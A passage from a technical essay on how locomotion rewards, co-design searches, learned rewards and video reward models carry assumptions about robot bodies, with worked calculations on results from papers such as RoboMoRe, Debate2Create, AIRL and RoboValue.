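Bohlinger and colleagues explain that torques and accelerations are larger on bigger robots and that the penalties on them also grow with the number of joints. By their figures, Talos is 3.1 times as tall as the small humanoid OP3 and 30 times as heavy, almost exactly the cube of the height ratio. Holding the same posture should therefore take about 94 times the torque, and the squared penalty should be about 8,800 times as large. They made the torque coefficient only 20 times smaller for Talos than for OP3.

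This mismatch has little effect because the penalty is small to begin with. Supporting OP3's weight at a horizontal distance of 5 centimetres takes about 1.5 newton metres, which incurs a penalty of 0.0009 per step. The penalty for Talos in the equivalent posture is about 0.4. Both robots can earn up to 4 for matching the commanded velocity, so the penalty is negligible for OP3 and moderate for Talos.

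The shared coefficients also affect robots differently depending on their size. Each robot has its own normal walking height, but the penalty for departing from it is always 30 times the squared difference in metres. If trunk height is roughly proportional to overall height, the penalty for crouching by a fifth is about 190 times as large for Talos as for the 12-centimetre-high Bittle. The air-time term compares every foot's time off the ground with half a second, although small legs swing faster. The velocity reward also has a fixed tolerance. A robot that stands still when commanded to move at 0.3 metres per second gets 70 per cent of the full reward, even if it is only 17 centimetres long and that speed would be brisk for it. The Bittle has the largest velocity coefficient of the 16 robots, perhaps partly to compensate for this.

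Bohlinger and colleagues also tested one set of coefficients for all 16 robots. They chose high coefficients for matching the command and low ones for the penalties, and raised the penalties slowly. When scored with the tuned coefficients, the resulting policy was only slightly worse than the policy trained with them. This is good evidence that learning to walk doesn't require precise weights for each body. The shared set works by keeping the penalties light enough for the robots that have the most trouble with them, but each robot still needs its own normal height and joint angles.

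The reward for the larger collection GENBOT-1K averages over joints and feet, but this doesn't make scores comparable across body types. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* notes that reward scales differ between humanoids, quadrupeds and hexapods, partly because the formula isn't normalised. Humanoids, for example, experience larger contact forces on the ground. Totals of 20 for a humanoid and a hexapod therefore don't represent equally good walking, even though both come from the same underlying reward.

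The training procedure also multiplies every penalty by a number between 0 and 1 that isn't in the list of coefficients. This number rises when a robot finishes an episode without falling and keeps its average velocity error below 0.4 metres per second, and drops otherwise. A robot that keeps falling therefore trains under lighter penalties than one that walks well, so two robots with identical coefficients can learn from different rewards.

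In *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) came closest to using ratios throughout. They trained an improved URMA on 50 robots, varying the robots' sizes, masses, motors and joints to produce up to 10 million bodies in a training run. They defined the training settings as percentages of the values in each robot's description file, which let them use the same reward coefficients for all 50. For each new robot, an engineer needs to supply only the normal joint angles and the gains of the low-level motor controller.

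The policy controlled two real quadrupeds that it hadn't trained on, including one with an extra joint in its spine. An unseen humanoid, the Booster T1, walked forwards and sideways under the policy but often fell when turning or walking backwards. Bohlinger and Peters compared different networks rather than different rewards, so these results don't show how much the percentages helped. The normal joint angles also still depend on an engineer's idea of how each robot ought to stand.

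Thresholds set as percentages of joint limits can also go wrong, because they depend on where zero is. The GENBOT-1K reward penalises a joint that goes beyond 90 per cent of its limits. The basic quadruped's knee moves between −2.72 and −0.84 radians. Ninety per cent of the lower limit is −2.45, which leaves a safety margin. Ninety per cent of the upper limit is −0.76, which is beyond the point where the knee stops, so the formula as printed applies no penalty as the knee approaches that limit.

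*LocoFormer* (2025) also uses procedurally generated tasks to train a controller that adapts to different bodies using a long record of its recent experience. The paper lists the need to design those tasks by hand as a limitation and says that this might be hard in general. Training on more bodies therefore doesn't remove the designer's assumptions, since someone still decides which bodies the program can generate.

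### Locked joints and missing legs

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* reports a test of one of these controllers on a real Go2 robot with a restricted right rear knee. The paper says the knee's range of motion was restricted both "by 20%" and "to 20%", so it is unclear whether the knee kept 80% or 20% of its normal range. Without further training, the robot held the leg further back and walked with a stable limp, both indoors and on gravel.

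The policy had learned by imitating specialist policies for 817 simulated robots, some with restricted joints, and no reward was calculated during the test on the real robot. The limp is evidence that the behaviour transferred, but it doesn't show whether the reward would have scored the limp sensibly. The team generated its robots by shrinking each joint's range around its normal angle, which made sensible scoring easier because every simulated robot could still reach its normal pose.

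If a robot with 12 joints had a knee locked half a radian from its normal angle, the penalty for departing from the normal pose would subtract 0.3 from its reward at every step, with the penalties at full strength. The maximum reward for matching the commanded velocity is 2. No gait could avoid this penalty, so it wouldn't change which gait was best for that robot, but it would lower the robot's score in any comparison with an undamaged one, even if both followed the command perfectly.

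Removing a leg also causes a problem for the symmetry term, which compares left feet with right feet. If a foot is missing, an engineer has to decide whether to drop that pair or count the missing foot as permanently off the ground. The velocity terms need no such decision as long as the torso remains. Similarly, Cully and colleagues' damaged hexapod could still score its gaits by speed.

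## Experiments that change the body and the reward together

When a robot loses a leg or gains wheels, an engineer has to decide which terms of its reward still make sense. Some co-design researchers leave that decision to a program, which writes a new reward for each body it proposes. The program then trains a policy on that reward and scores the trained robot with a separate measure that is the same for every body.

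The outer measure has to be separate because training rewards aren't comparable. If one reward gives 1 point per metre and another gives 10, a robot trained on the second collects ten times as many points for the same walk. A program that picked the candidate with the most training reward would tend to favour rewards that give more points for the same behaviour.

In symbols, let m be a body, r a training reward, π(m, r) the policy that results from training m on r, and S the outer measure. The program looks for the pair (m, r) with the highest value of

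S(m, π(m, r)).

The usual nested search over bodies and controllers is the special case in which r and S are the same function. Either way, the loop takes a lot of computation. Even a small change of body can make a learned controller useless, as Wang and colleagues point out, so each candidate typically needs training from scratch.

*Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (Ha, 2018) used an early and simpler version, in which one learning algorithm adjusted both the dimensions of the body and the weights of the neural network. Each leg part of a simulated Ant could grow or shrink by up to 75 per cent. The average score over ten runs was 3,139 with the original body and 5,267 with a learned one.

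For a two-legged walker, Ha also tried multiplying the training reward by 1 + log(original leg area / new leg area) to encourage smaller legs. He reported the results on the unmultiplied score, which made it an outer measure. In one run the legs shrank to 8 per cent of their original area and the robot scored 323, compared with 347 for the original body. If the logarithm is natural, the multiplier for those legs is about 3.5, so the training score would have been about 1,140 and would have looked like a large improvement.

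When Ha loosened the 75 per cent limit, the algorithm could produce an extremely tall walker that fell over and landed at the exit, much as Sims's creatures had done.

### Rolling and jumping on short and long legs

Fang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMoRe*, argued that a fixed reward limits co-design because different bodies suit different ways of moving. They tested this on two versions of the Ant, one bulky with short legs and one slender with long legs. They trained each body on two rewards, one that added a term for angular velocity to the standard reward to encourage rolling, and one that added a term for bouncing to encourage jumping. The table gives the average distance travelled, with distance divided by the body's volume in brackets.

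| Body | Rolling reward | Jumping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short legs | 108.83 (289) | 37.39 (110) |
| Long legs | 5.13 (125) | 59.94 (1,458) |

Fang and colleagues label the four results only by letter, but the order can be inferred from their explanation that the short-legged Ant did better at rolling and the long-legged one at jumping. Dividing each distance by the bracketed figure gives implied volumes of 0.041 for both long-legged results, and 0.38 and 0.34 for the short-legged ones, which is consistent with that order. The two short-legged volumes should be equal if the body was the same, so one of the published numbers may be slightly wrong.

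An engineer who chose a reward before comparing the bodies would in effect be choosing the body too. The short-legged Ant went 21 times as far as the long-legged one under the rolling reward, but the long-legged Ant went 1.6 times as far under the jumping reward.

Giving each body the reward that suits it removes this problem, but the ranking of the bodies then depends on the measure used to compare them. The short-legged roller travels farther than the long-legged jumper, 108.83 to 59.94, but the jumper travels about five times as far per unit of volume.

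The full RoboMoRe method uses the second of these measures, which Fang and colleagues call efficiency. A language model is asked to propose 25 bodies and five rewards, making each proposal quite different from the earlier ones. The program trains all 125 combinations and keeps the best 5 per cent. It then revises the body and the reward in turn, and accepts a revision only if it raises efficiency.

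To find out how much the new rewards contributed, Fang and colleagues also ran the search with the standard reward held fixed:

| Task | Efficiency with new body, standard reward | Efficiency with new body and new reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,190 | 10,464 | +69% |
| Half-Cheetah | 67,992 | 129,441 | +90% |
| Hopper | 1,654 | 1,951 | +18% |
| Walker | 1,401 | 1,483 | +6% |
| Swimmer | 22,010 | 21,931 | −0.4% |

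Fang and colleagues think that reward design helps more when the body has more adjustable dimensions. The two extremes fit this explanation, since the Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional runner, has 24 such dimensions and the Swimmer, a chain of three links, has six. They give no error ranges for their results here, so the Walker's 6 per cent may be noise. The efficiencies are also much lower than in their main comparison, where the Ant reaches 31,038, so they are useful only for comparison with each other.

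On the Ant, changing the body made far more difference than changing the reward. With the standard reward, changing the body raised efficiency from 22 to 6,190. But each condition was a separate search that could end with a different body, so the experiment doesn't show how the same body performs under different rewards.

### Crossing old and new bodies with old and new rewards

Qiu and Cygan (2026), in *Debate2Create*, made that comparison. In their method, one language-model agent proposes the dimensions of a body and a second criticises the proposal. After the first agent has revised the body, the second writes rewards for it. Each round produces four bodies with four rewards apiece, so a search of five rounds trains 80 policies. Further language-model "judges" comment on speed, stability, energy use and novelty, but they have no say in the ranking. The program ranks the pairs by

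S = d₀ + d₁ + … + d_(T−1),

where d_t is the robot's distance from the origin at step t and T is the number of steps. A robot that moves away at constant speed scores roughly half its final distance multiplied by T.

Qiu and Cygan then combined the bodies and rewards they had found with the standard ones, and trained each combination five times. These are the mean scores:

| Body | Reward | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker2D |
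|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 14,886 | 21,251 | 4,183 | 926 | 9,596 |
| Standard | New | 17,402 | 22,195 | 5,383 | 904 | 11,027 |
| New | Standard | 42,773 | 26,266 | 3,677 | 9,379 | 10,552 |
| New | New | 47,084 | 28,517 | 6,257 | 8,639 | 13,062 |

If the new reward added the same number of points on either body, the gain from changing both would equal the gain from the new body alone plus the gain from the new reward alone. The interaction term is whatever remains after subtracting those two gains from the total. For the Ant it is

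47,084 − 42,773 − 17,402 + 14,886 = 1,795.

The same calculation for all five tasks gives:

| Source of gain | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New body alone | 27,887 | 5,015 | −506 | 8,453 | 956 |
| New reward alone | 2,516 | 944 | 1,200 | −22 | 1,431 |
| Interaction | 1,795 | 1,307 | 1,380 | −718 | 1,079 |
| Total | 32,198 | 7,266 | 2,074 | 7,713 | 3,466 |
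| Interaction as share of total | 6% | 18% | 67% | −9% | 31% |

Most of the Ant's large improvement came from a better body, which does nearly as well under the standard reward. The Hopper is the best evidence for choosing body and reward together. Its new body scores 3,677 under the standard reward, below the old body's 4,183, so a program that compared the two bodies under that reward would have rejected the new one. Under the reward chosen with it, the new body scores 6,257, the highest of the four combinations of body and reward.

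The positive interactions for the Ant, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D are less certain. If the five training runs of each combination are independent, the standard errors of these interactions are about 1,500, 930 and 630, and each interaction is less than twice its standard error. The standard error is about 190 for the Hopper and 45 for the Swimmer, whose interactions are clear but have opposite signs. The Swimmer's new body did better with the standard reward than with the one the program had written for it. Fang and colleagues' search also gained nothing from new rewards on the Swimmer.

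The new rewards also don't seem to have been closely fitted to the new bodies. They raised the standard body's score on four of the five tasks, by 17 per cent on the Ant, 4 per cent on the Half-Cheetah, 29 per cent on the Hopper and 15 per cent on Walker2D. Qiu and Cygan suggest that the rewards capture principles of locomotion that carry over between bodies. That is plausible for these robots, but the test was easy because every new body had the same parts and joints as the standard one and differed only in its dimensions. Every term in a reward therefore still referred to something in either body.

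### What the new rewards keep from the old body

The rewards in both studies still contain numbers and terms from the standard tasks. Debate2Create's reward for the Ant penalises the torso for moving away from 0.75 metres, the standard Ant's starting height. Its Hopper reward gives a posture bonus only within the height and tilt limits of the standard Hopper task. The language model may have taken these numbers from the environment's code. It may also have reproduced them from its training data, since Qiu and Cygan acknowledge that the data for such models probably included these well-known tasks.

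The Ant's height penalty probably does little harm, because it can never exceed 0.12 per step, whereas the speed term, 2.2 tanh(v/3), can approach 2.2. But the speed term reaches 96 per cent of its maximum at 6 metres per second, so running faster than that adds little to the training reward.

Fang and colleagues removed the standard reward from the code they showed to the language model, but the model could still call the functions that compute the standard terms. The model's best Ant reward adds a term for drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second and keeps both the control cost and the healthy bonus. By the volume calculation, the Ant trained on this reward has about 1/34 of the standard Ant's volume. A standard Ant shrunk evenly to that volume would start with its torso at about 0.23 metres, barely above the standard lower limit of 0.2. A design with thinner legs could stand taller at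 the same volume, but the limit would still restrict how small the robot could get.

The best Half-Cheetah reward includes a term for symmetry between left and right limbs, although a Half-Cheetah has one front leg and one back leg. The code treats every second motor command as "left" and the rest as "right", so in the standard motor order it compares the back thigh with the back shin, the back foot with the front thigh, and the front shin with the front foot.

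The meaningless symmetry term stayed in the reward because another term, exp(speed / control cost) − 1, far outweighs it. At 5 metres per second and a control cost of 0.5, this term is about 22,000, while the symmetry term is always between −1 and 0. The program kept the reward because the robot trained on it scored well, and the search doesn't check whether each term refers to a real feature of the body.

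### The measure that ranks the pairs

After the program has found the best reward it can for each body, the score of body m is

V(m) = max over r of S(m, π(m, r)).

The reward affects what the robot learns, but the program compares bodies only by S, the outer measure. Fitting a reward to each body therefore moves the assumption about bodies from the reward to S.

Fang and colleagues' Half-Cheetah shows how much that can matter:

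| Half-Cheetah | Distance | Efficiency | Implied volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human design | 253.69 | 11,975 | 0.0212 |
| RoboMoRe | 135.71 | 495,374 | 0.000274 |

The new robot travels only 53 per cent as far, but it is about 41 times as efficient because its body has about 1/77 of the volume.

Shrinking alone could account for most of the 41-fold gain in distance per unit of volume. Under the scaling rules used for the doubled Ant, this measure is proportional to √L/L³, or L^(−2.5), where L is the body's length. A Half-Cheetah shrunk evenly to 1/77 of its volume would be a little under a quarter as long and travel about 48 per cent as far, which is about 37 times the distance per unit of volume. This is a rough estimate, because the program could set 24 dimensions separately, and the distance a real scaled copy travelled would also depend on its motors.

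Fang and colleagues compared their method, RoboMoRe, with Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses a statistical model of past results to decide what to try next. The Ant designed by Bayesian optimisation travelled 390 and RoboMoRe's travelled 165, but RoboMoRe's was so much smaller that it was 44 times as efficient, measured as distance divided by volume. They divide by volume to encourage economical designs and discourage "brute-force scaling". This is a sensible choice if material is the main cost, but the Ant from Bayesian optimisation is better for someone who needs a robot to cover ground.

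RoboMoRe's results also look very different under Debate2Create's protocol. In Fang and colleagues' own tests, RoboMoRe's Hopper travelled 15.10, compared with 6.86 for the human design. In Qiu and Cygan's simulator, RoboMoRe's designs scored 5 per cent of the standard robot's score on the Hopper and zero on Walker2D. Qiu and Cygan inspected the failed designs from RoboMoRe and Bayesian optimisation and found bodies that probably couldn't stand, including Walker2D designs with legs thicker than they were long. The two studies differ in simulator and training as well as in outer measure, so we can't tell how much of the reversal comes from the measure.

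Debate2Create's measure doesn't include volume or any body part except the point used to track the robot's position, but it may depend on posture through the rules that end an episode. *LACE-CRAFT* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which adopted the same benchmark, explains that a robot earns nothing after its episode terminates. If the evaluation keeps the standard torso-height limits for the Hopper and Walker2D, a very short robot that hops well will score almost nothing, even though the formula for S doesn't include height.

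Qiu and Cygan compared S with the standard return, the total of the standard reward over an episode. The rank correlation between them averaged 0.61 over the five tasks, and the best design by S was on average at the 97th percentile by standard return. The two measures thus agreed reasonably well about which designs are good, but much less about which are best. Their top ten lists had one design in common on average, and none on the Swimmer or Walker2D. Co-design usually produces a single design, so the choice of measure could easily change which robot someone builds.

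The score also depends on training. When Wen and colleagues re-ran Debate2Create with a newer language model and 30 candidates instead of 80, the new Ant scored only 1.2 times as much as the standard one, whereas Qiu and Cygan had found a ratio of 3.2. Much of the difference comes from the standard Ant, which scored 27,363 in the re-run and 14,886 in the original. In a search with Wen and colleagues' own method, one Ant scored 54,646 when the program first selected it, and two more rounds of training with the same body and reward raised its score to 64,253. If the program had trained this Ant less than its rivals, it might have rejected a good body.

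Robots with different bodies can get nearly identical scores for different reasons. *Beyond Task Reward* (Zhang, 2026) compared two simulated soft robots that scored 10.58 and 10.60 with their trained controllers. Zhang then replaced each controller with a simple rhythmic signal with four adjustable numbers and no sensor input. The first robot scored 5.93 and the second 2.12, so the first body evidently relied less on a sophisticated controller.

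However, the result of this extra test depends on how the simple controller is specified. In the version above, each actuator's timing depended on its position in the body. When Zhang based the timing on the actuator's number in a list instead, the robots' ranking reversed, with scores of 1.66 and 2.06. Under this second version, renumbering the actuators could change the score of an otherwise unchanged body. Zhang therefore recommends reporting a body's results under several kinds of controller, each clearly specified, instead of a single number.

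An outer measure can avoid referring to body parts if the task is defined by something outside the robot. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), language-model agents design robots to cross obstacles. Of the 120 final designs, 87 drive on wheels and eight on treads, while the other 25 use legs, rotors or arms where the obstacle requires them. A test of whether the robot gets across can compare all of these without using leg length or torso height. The obstacle's fixed size still favours some bodies over others, but that is appropriate if the robot will have to cross obstacles of that size in use.

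## Learned rewards tested on a different body

Researchers can try to learn a reward from demonstrations of the task instead of writing one for each new body, by hand or with a language model. The demonstrator often has a different body from the learner, as when a person shows a robot what to do. The learner then has to work out which of its own actions correspond to the demonstrator's. Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn, who studied imitation in animals and robots, called this the correspondence problem.

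Nehaniv and Dautenhahn distinguished between copying movements, states and effects. Suppose a person pushes a box half a metre across a table by straightening one arm. A humanoid robot can copy the movement by turning its joints through the same angles, but if its arm is shorter, its hand may never reach the box. It can copy the states by keeping its hand where the person's hand was at each moment, which takes different joint angles. A wheeled robot with no arms can do neither, but if it is on the table, it can copy the effect by driving into the box and pushing it half a metre.

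When bodies differ this much, only the effect carries over. This fits the earlier test for invariance, in which the score depends on the outcome in the world and not on which body produced it. But a demonstration doesn't show which effects matter. The person may have wanted the box half a metre further on, next to the lamp, or just out of the way.

### How a learned reward absorbs the old body

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. An engineer can then train a new policy on that reward, perhaps for a robot with different legs. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version called AIRL and tested whether its rewards still work after such a change.

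AIRL trains a policy together with a second network, the discriminator, which estimates whether an action came from the expert or from the learner. In the simplest form, the discriminator computes

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)]

Here s is the state, a is the action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the learner chooses a in state s. The function f is what AIRL learns, and it serves as the reward. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the discriminator can't tell them apart, so D is ½ everywhere. That requires exp f(s, a) to equal π(a | s), which by then is the expert's own policy π_E. So

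f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s).

The reward for an action is now the logarithm of the probability that the expert would take it. This is enough to reproduce the expert's behaviour on the same body, but on a different body it still rewards the motor commands that suited the original, regardless of their effect.

Fu and colleagues trace the problem to a result about reward shaping that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. For any function Φ of the state, the best policy stays the same if the reward r becomes

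r̂ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The additions cancel along any path, because the amount added on reaching a state equals the discounted amount subtracted on leaving it. An expert would behave in the same way under r and r̂, so demonstrations can't reveal which of them the expert was following.

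The difference matters on a new body. A reward that takes only the state and the action as inputs has no access to s′. Its shaping term has to use T(s, a), the state that the action led to on the old body:

r̂(s, a) = r(s) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s).

The same action may lead to a different state on the new body, but the formula still includes the reward for reaching T(s, a), so the additions no longer cancel.

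For example, imagine a robot on a track with three positions. It earns 1 point for each step it begins at the right-hand end, and γ is 0.9. A positive command moves it one position to the right and a negative command moves it one to the left, except that it can't go past either end. If the robot always does its best, its future points are worth 10 at the right-hand end, 9 in the middle and 8.1 at the left-hand end. With those values as Φ, the learned reward is:

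| Position | Positive command | Negative command |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | −0.81 |
| Middle | 0 | −1.71 |
| Right | 0 | −0.90 |

A robot trained on this table correctly learns to give the positive command every time. If an engineer then fits the motor backwards, a positive command moves the robot left, but the table still gives that command the highest score. The robot drives to the left-hand end and stays there, with a perfect score from the table but none of the points that the expert was collecting.

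### What the theorem on state-only rewards assumes

To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split the learned function into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h can absorb any shaping during training. Afterwards, the engineer discards h and trains the new body on g, which depends only on the state. On the track, g would be one point higher at the right-hand end than elsewhere, and a robot with a reversed motor could use g to learn to give negative commands.

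Fu and colleagues prove that if a state-only reward gives the right policy on the old body, it also gives the right policy under any other dynamics. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the true reward depends only on the state, which rules out the standard Ant reward because of its penalty for motor commands. It also assumes that the learned reward reproduces the expert's preferences between actions exactly, whereas a real algorithm learns from a limited number of demonstrations and with some error.

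The theorem also requires every state of the old body to be linked to every other. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Suppose the demonstrator can only alternate between left steps and right steps. Adding an extra point for each left step to the learned reward wouldn't change that body's behaviour, because it can't take left steps more often. But a new body that can hop might spend all its time hopping on its left foot. The theorem excludes this case because no state of the old body can lead to both a left step and a right step.

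Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend only on the current state, but this is too strong as written. The 1999 result implies that a shaping term cancels on every body if it uses the state the robot actually reaches. On the track with the reversed motor, such a reward would give 0 for moving right from the middle and −1.71 for moving left, whichever command caused the move. Shaping is harmful only when a command is still scored by its old result.

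### The disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random problems with 16 states and four actions. When the learned reward depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. After they changed where the actions led, a policy trained on that reward was still optimal, while one trained on a reward that depended on both state and action did only slightly better than choosing at random.

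They then ran two harder tests. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after a wall had moved. In the other, AIRL learned a reward from a healthy four-legged Ant running forwards, and the researchers used it to train an Ant with two front legs disabled and shrunk. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives these mean scores over five runs, all measured on the true reward:

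| Method | Inputs to the learned reward | Maze | Disabled Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, old policy reused | none | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO, trained on the true reward | none | −8.45 | 315.5 |

GAN-GCL is an earlier method that evaluates whole runs instead of single actions. GAIL imitates the expert's policy without producing a reusable reward. TRPO is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and its score shows what an agent can achieve when the true reward is available.

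In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. On the disabled Ant it produced only 41 per cent of the true reward's score, but every other transfer method failed to move the Ant forwards at all. The healthy Ant had run sideways, but the disabled one turned to face the direction of travel and crawled with its hind legs. Copying the demonstrated movements could not have produced this gait, so the learned reward had captured something about moving forwards.

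Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, ran AIRL on the same task using code from Fu and colleagues but could not match the published performance. They copied the published score of 130.3 into their own comparison. They also gave GAIL's score as −29.9, which is its score in the maze.

Their AIRL may have failed because of the learning algorithm. They had replaced TRPO with SAC, and their version also did badly on the ordinary Ant, Hopper and Walker, where the body did not change. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also found that rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly in at least one group of tests. It recommends learning the reward with PPO and using SAC only to train the new policy.

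The broader finding has better support than the exact figure. f-IRL, which learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state, scored 141.1 on the disabled Ant. An older method, also restricted to state-only rewards, scored 145.5. With up to 50 demonstrations, the best f-IRL run reached 232.5. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports 175.5 for AIRL with a state-only reward and 46.1 with a state-and-action reward, which was much worse but not useless.

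The results for an Ant with legs twice as long are harder to interpret. In *oIRL* (2020), AIRL scored −11.6 on this body, compared with 142.9 for a policy trained on the true reward. But the paper describes moving the trained policy directly to the new body without retraining it. The score therefore shows that the old gait failed on longer legs, but not whether the learned reward would have worked.

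### Same variables, different dynamics

A learned reward of this kind is a network with a fixed list of inputs, so Fu and colleagues could apply it to the disabled Ant only because both Ants supply the same list. On their project page, they describe the test as keeping the reward function the same and changing the dynamics. If they had removed the legs completely or replaced them with wheels, some inputs would have had nothing to refer to, and neither the theorem nor the experiment covers that case.

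A reward that depends only on the state can still depend on the body, because the state includes leg angles. If every demonstration of forward motion shows the same rhythm of leg angles, a network trained on limited data may learn to reward the rhythm as well as the motion. This could explain some of the gap between 130.3 and 315.5, although the experiment can't separate this effect from ordinary errors in learning or in training the new policy.

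### Learning progress from video

A reward that takes images as its input doesn't need the agents to share a list of joints. *XIRL* (2021), by Kevin Zakka, Andy Zeng and colleagues, used such a reward for agents that had to sweep three blocks into a target zone in a simulated two-dimensional world. One agent had a gripper, and the others were sticks of three different lengths. A long stick can push all the blocks at once, but a short one has to make several trips, so copying another agent's movements would be little use.

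The researchers trained a network to turn each video frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding. During training, the program takes a frame from one video, finds the frame with the closest embedding in a second video, and then finds the closest match to that frame in the first video. It adjusts the network until the second search usually returns the original frame. Frames from the same stage of the task then have similar embeddings, even if they show different agents.

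Zakka and colleagues learned a reward from videos of some agents, then used it to train an agent of another shape. They also used videos of people to train a simulated robot. Unlike the disabled Ant, these learners didn't share the demonstrators' joints. The reward increases as the embedding of the learner's current image approaches the average embedding of the demonstrations' final frames.

The method replaces assumptions about joints with assumptions about images and the order of events. It works best if every agent passes through similar stages on the way to a similar final scene. The sticks don't always do this, because an agent that pushes all three blocks at once never produces a scene with one block delivered and two still waiting. The reward also requires a camera view that shows the result and doesn't look very different from the demonstrations.

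### Video reward models on a second robot

Newer models estimate progress on many tasks from video and a written instruction. Some estimate how complete the task is, while others estimate the remaining time or compare two moments to estimate which is further along. Developers use the scores to select training data and as rewards for training policies. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 such models, including general-purpose models prompted to estimate progress, without giving them any demonstrations of the tasks.

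The benchmark has 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world. Most of the simulation recordings use an ARX robot, which the researchers replaced with a pair of UR5e arms to test the models on a different body. In the real world, they replaced an AgiBot Genie02 with a pair of ARX arms. They kept the goals the same and did not adapt the models to the new robots.

Success accuracy is calculated for each task from pairs of one successful run and one failed run. It is the share of pairs in which the model gives the successful run the higher final score, so guessing would get about 50 per cent. A separate test uses long recordings in which similar-looking scenes recur. For instance, if a robot has to put three spoonfuls of sugar in a cup, its arm may be in the same position after each one, and the model has to track how many the robot has added. The score for this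 test is the rank correlation between the model's estimates and time, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Success, standard robots | Success, other robots | Progress with history, standard robots | Progress with history, other robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.43 | 90.25 | 89.82 | 78.01 |
| Flora | 89.95 | 91.51 | 90.52 | 81.88 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.62 | 89.00 | 52.15 | 40.43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.08 | 90.82 | 55.64 | 47.95 |
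| TOPReward-32B | 59.81 | 71.07 | 90.72 | 92.65 |

Flora and TOPReward are reward models for robots, and the other three are general-purpose models. The best models recognised success about equally well on both sets of robots. But on progress with history, 12 of the 17 models scored lower with the other robots, including GPT-6.1 Sol by about 12 points and Flora by about 9.

Changing the scenery affected the two leading models less than changing the robot did. In new surroundings, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 88.70 on progress with history and Flora scored 93.74, so their lower scores with the other robots don't look like a general weakness with unfamiliar images. Both models also followed ordinary forward progress about equally well on the two sets of robots, so their difficulty was mainly keeping track of what a robot had already done.

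The apparent exception, TOPReward-32B, has a misleadingly high score on progress with history, because a model whose estimate simply rose with time would get a perfect 100. To detect this, Liu and colleagues also played successful recordings forwards and then backwards, so a good estimate should rise and then fall. An estimate that always rose would score 0. TOPReward-32B scored 25.32 with the standard robots and 54.42 with the others, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol scored about 96 with both.

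A model can also recognise success but be fairly insensitive to the goal. A reward that gives a robot as much credit for moving the wrong object would be a poor guide to training on any body. Liu and colleagues tested this by showing models a successful run with the correct instruction and then with four altered ones, each changing the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. GPT-6.1 Sol rated progress highest under the correct instruction in 46.72 per cent of cases with the standard robots and 38.41 per cent with the others. Flora did so in 69.52 and 68.43 per cent of cases, respectively.

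The models in the table were given no demonstrations from the standard robots, so their results compare how well they judge two sets of robots. A stricter test of transfer gives a model an example on one robot and then has it judge another. Liu and colleagues adapted a model called ProcVLM to each task with one demonstration from the standard robot. Its recognition of success again transferred better than its estimates of progress. Success accuracy was 83.04 with the standard robot and 84.01 with the other, but the score for ordinary progress fell from 91.40 to 86.40 and the score for progress with history fell from 23.95 to 14.86.

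These results cover a small change of body, since all the robots have two arms with grippers, one camera on the head and one on each wrist. A change to legs, a single arm or a body without grippers could have a much larger effect. The recordings also differ between robots, so small changes in score may be due to easier or harder examples. This is quite likely, because 13 of the 17 models had higher success accuracy with the other robots.

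In addition, human operators controlled the robots with virtual-reality controllers and the models scored the recordings afterwards, so no policy was trying to maximise the scores. A policy trained on a reward model may find ways to score well without doing the task, sometimes through behaviour that no operator would have thought to demonstrate. Several models raised their estimates while a robot tried to correct a mistake and often didn't lower them when the attempt failed. A robot trained on such a model might learn to attempt corrections without fixing anything. The tests of AIRL and XIRL were smaller, but both trained an agent on the learned reward.

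### Safe actions depend on the body

Even a reward that measured success perfectly would not identify which actions are safe for a robot's body. Many controllers that work across different robots specify only how the hand should move, and each robot computes its own joint movements. Two arms can therefore move their hands along the same path while their elbows follow different paths.

Suppose two arms each have their hand 60 centimetres from the shoulder. One has two 35-centimetre segments, so its elbow sticks out 18 centimetres from the straight line between shoulder and hand. The other has two 50-centimetre segments, so its elbow sticks out 40 centimetres. The longer arm would hit a glass 40 centimetres to the side, and the shorter arm would miss it by 22 centimetres.

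Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, trained a single safety filter for several robots. The filter checks each action that the main controller proposes and replaces it if a collision looks unavoidable afterwards. It relies on a quantity h(s), the smallest distance between an obstacle and any part of the robot or an object it is holding, which is negative if they overlap. The value of a state is the smallest distance that will ever occur if the robot does its best to stay clear from then on:

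V(s) = min { h(s), max over a of V(T(s, a)) }.

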